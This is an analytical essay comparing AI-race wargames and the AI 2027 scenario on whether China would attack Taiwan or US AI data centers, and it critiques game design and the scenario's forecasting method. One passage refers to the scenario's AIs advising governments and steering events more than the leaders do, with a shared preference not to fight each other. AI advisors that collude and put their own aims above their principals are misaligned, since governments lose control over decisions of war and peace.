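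Still, the exercise points to a short campaign of missile strikes, an option that the hawks in AI 2027 don't mention when they talk about a blockade or a full invasion. Strikes could begin much sooner than an invasion and might stop chip exports almost at once. The Syracuse group was sharply divided over a blockade. Some saw it as an ideal way to apply gradual pressure, while others thought it would invite the US Navy to intervene and give Taiwan time to prepare.

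American leaders may find it hard to tell which of these plans China has chosen. In the CSIS exercise, members of Congress played the American government in a crisis set in the summer of 2027. The Chinese military was holding its largest drills yet around Taiwan and effectively quarantining the island. Defense One (2026) reported that this left American officials unsure whether Beijing was applying pressure, imposing a de facto blockade or preparing for something larger. In AI 2027, China and the United States both move forces around Taiwan in February 2027, so their leaders could face the same uncertainty. They could start a war by misreading a military exercise, even if they judged the state of the AI race correctly.

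### How players and rules shape the result

These games disagree about how aggressive China would be, but they also ask their players different questions:

| Exercise | Who plays Beijing | What the rules settle in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | Mostly Europeans and Americans with an interest in AI | Very powerful AI is possible and could come soon |
| AI Futures exercise with a worried China | A player told to be competent and afraid of AI | Superintelligence is about nine months away |
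| Syracuse | Every participant | China is planning a campaign against Taiwan |
| CSIS | An AI agent | China has already put a quarantine around Taiwan |

In the two games about AI, the designers have already convinced the players that AI will be decisive. Such games can show what people do after they recognize the danger, but not whether a real government would recognize it or how long it would argue about a spy's report first. Intelligence Rising does test whether players notice secret research, and the results are not reassuring. Hackers often took teams by surprise late in the game, after years of apparent success.

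The rules of Intelligence Rising probably encourage attacks. Military and cyber strength are among the ways to win, so players build them up. The designers also made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, although real progress turned out closer to the game's pace than they had thought. And because the game ends, a team about to lose on the last turn has nothing to lose by attacking.

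A game's results depend on its players as much as its rules. Many players of Intelligence Rising found it easier to play Western leaders than Chinese ones, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues couldn't tell whether the confident players were more accurate. Michaels and Williams admit that their experts may have overcorrected for what they saw as American misunderstandings of China. To avoid having Americans imitate Chinese leaders, CSIS trained an AI agent on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 known Chinese cyber operations. But AI players have weaknesses too. In the simulated Taiwan crisis in George Mason University's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an AI version of the National Security Council offered a broad range of responses but was sometimes unreliable and ignored specific questions.

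Some exercises have no players representing China. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes one from a RAND series on crises caused by advanced AI. The players work through a national security crisis with a simulated National Security Advisor. RAND's Rich Girven reports that the team ran its two-hour scenarios 52 times in about a year. Exercises like these can show whether American officials would recognize a decisive lead and agree on a response, but not what Beijing would do in the meantime.

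None of these games can supply a probability. Suppose there were 15 "most recent games" of Intelligence Rising and China seized TSMC in 5 of them. Even if each game were a fair and independent sample of the future, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 15% to 58%. The games are not independent, because the same three people designed them, ran them and wrote up the results. They give no count for most patterns, and they filled in the standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games.

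The games show which moves intelligent people consider when they are losing. An attack by the runner-up and a seizure of TSMC both came up too often to dismiss as one player's idea. A forecast that includes neither should at least explain why leaders would reject them.

### Why China doesn't act in the scenario

In AI 2027, China's leaders see the danger, but China does not act. By August 2027 they know that AIs are improving AI and that the US lead will probably grow. In the race ending, the General Secretary has grasped the danger by November, while he still has some time to act.

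The speed of events explains more, because the options China's leaders discuss are too slow. If China's leader ordered an invasion of Taiwan after the newspaper report in October, the troops might not be ready before OpenBrain had superintelligence in December. A blockade could begin sooner, but the loss of new chips would hardly slow OpenBrain in two months, and neither would a second theft. Missiles and sabotage wouldn't need months to take effect, but China's leaders never discuss using them against OpenBrain's data centers.

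The slowdown ending gives China more time to act. Seven months pass between Beijing's first talk of war and the treaty, and China still doesn't attack, so its restraint there must be a choice. Fear of nuclear war is the most likely reason. The same fear could explain China's restraint in the race ending, but only until about the end of 2027. After that, the AIs advising both governments influence events more than the leaders do, and they would rather not fight each other.

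So the inaction looks mainly like a choice, but AI 2027 doesn't show anyone making it. The choice is easy to miss partly because the team wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would most plausibly happen next. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Beijing orders an attack in each month from August to December 2027. Peace is by far the most likely outcome in any single month, so this method would produce five peaceful months, even though the chance of an attack at some point in that period is 41%.

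If the race lasted a year at the same monthly risk, the chance would be 72%. A slower race might also lower the monthly risk, because leaders would have less reason to fear a sudden loss of power. But they would have more meetings about whether to attack, and time to prepare attacks that are impractical in AI 2027.
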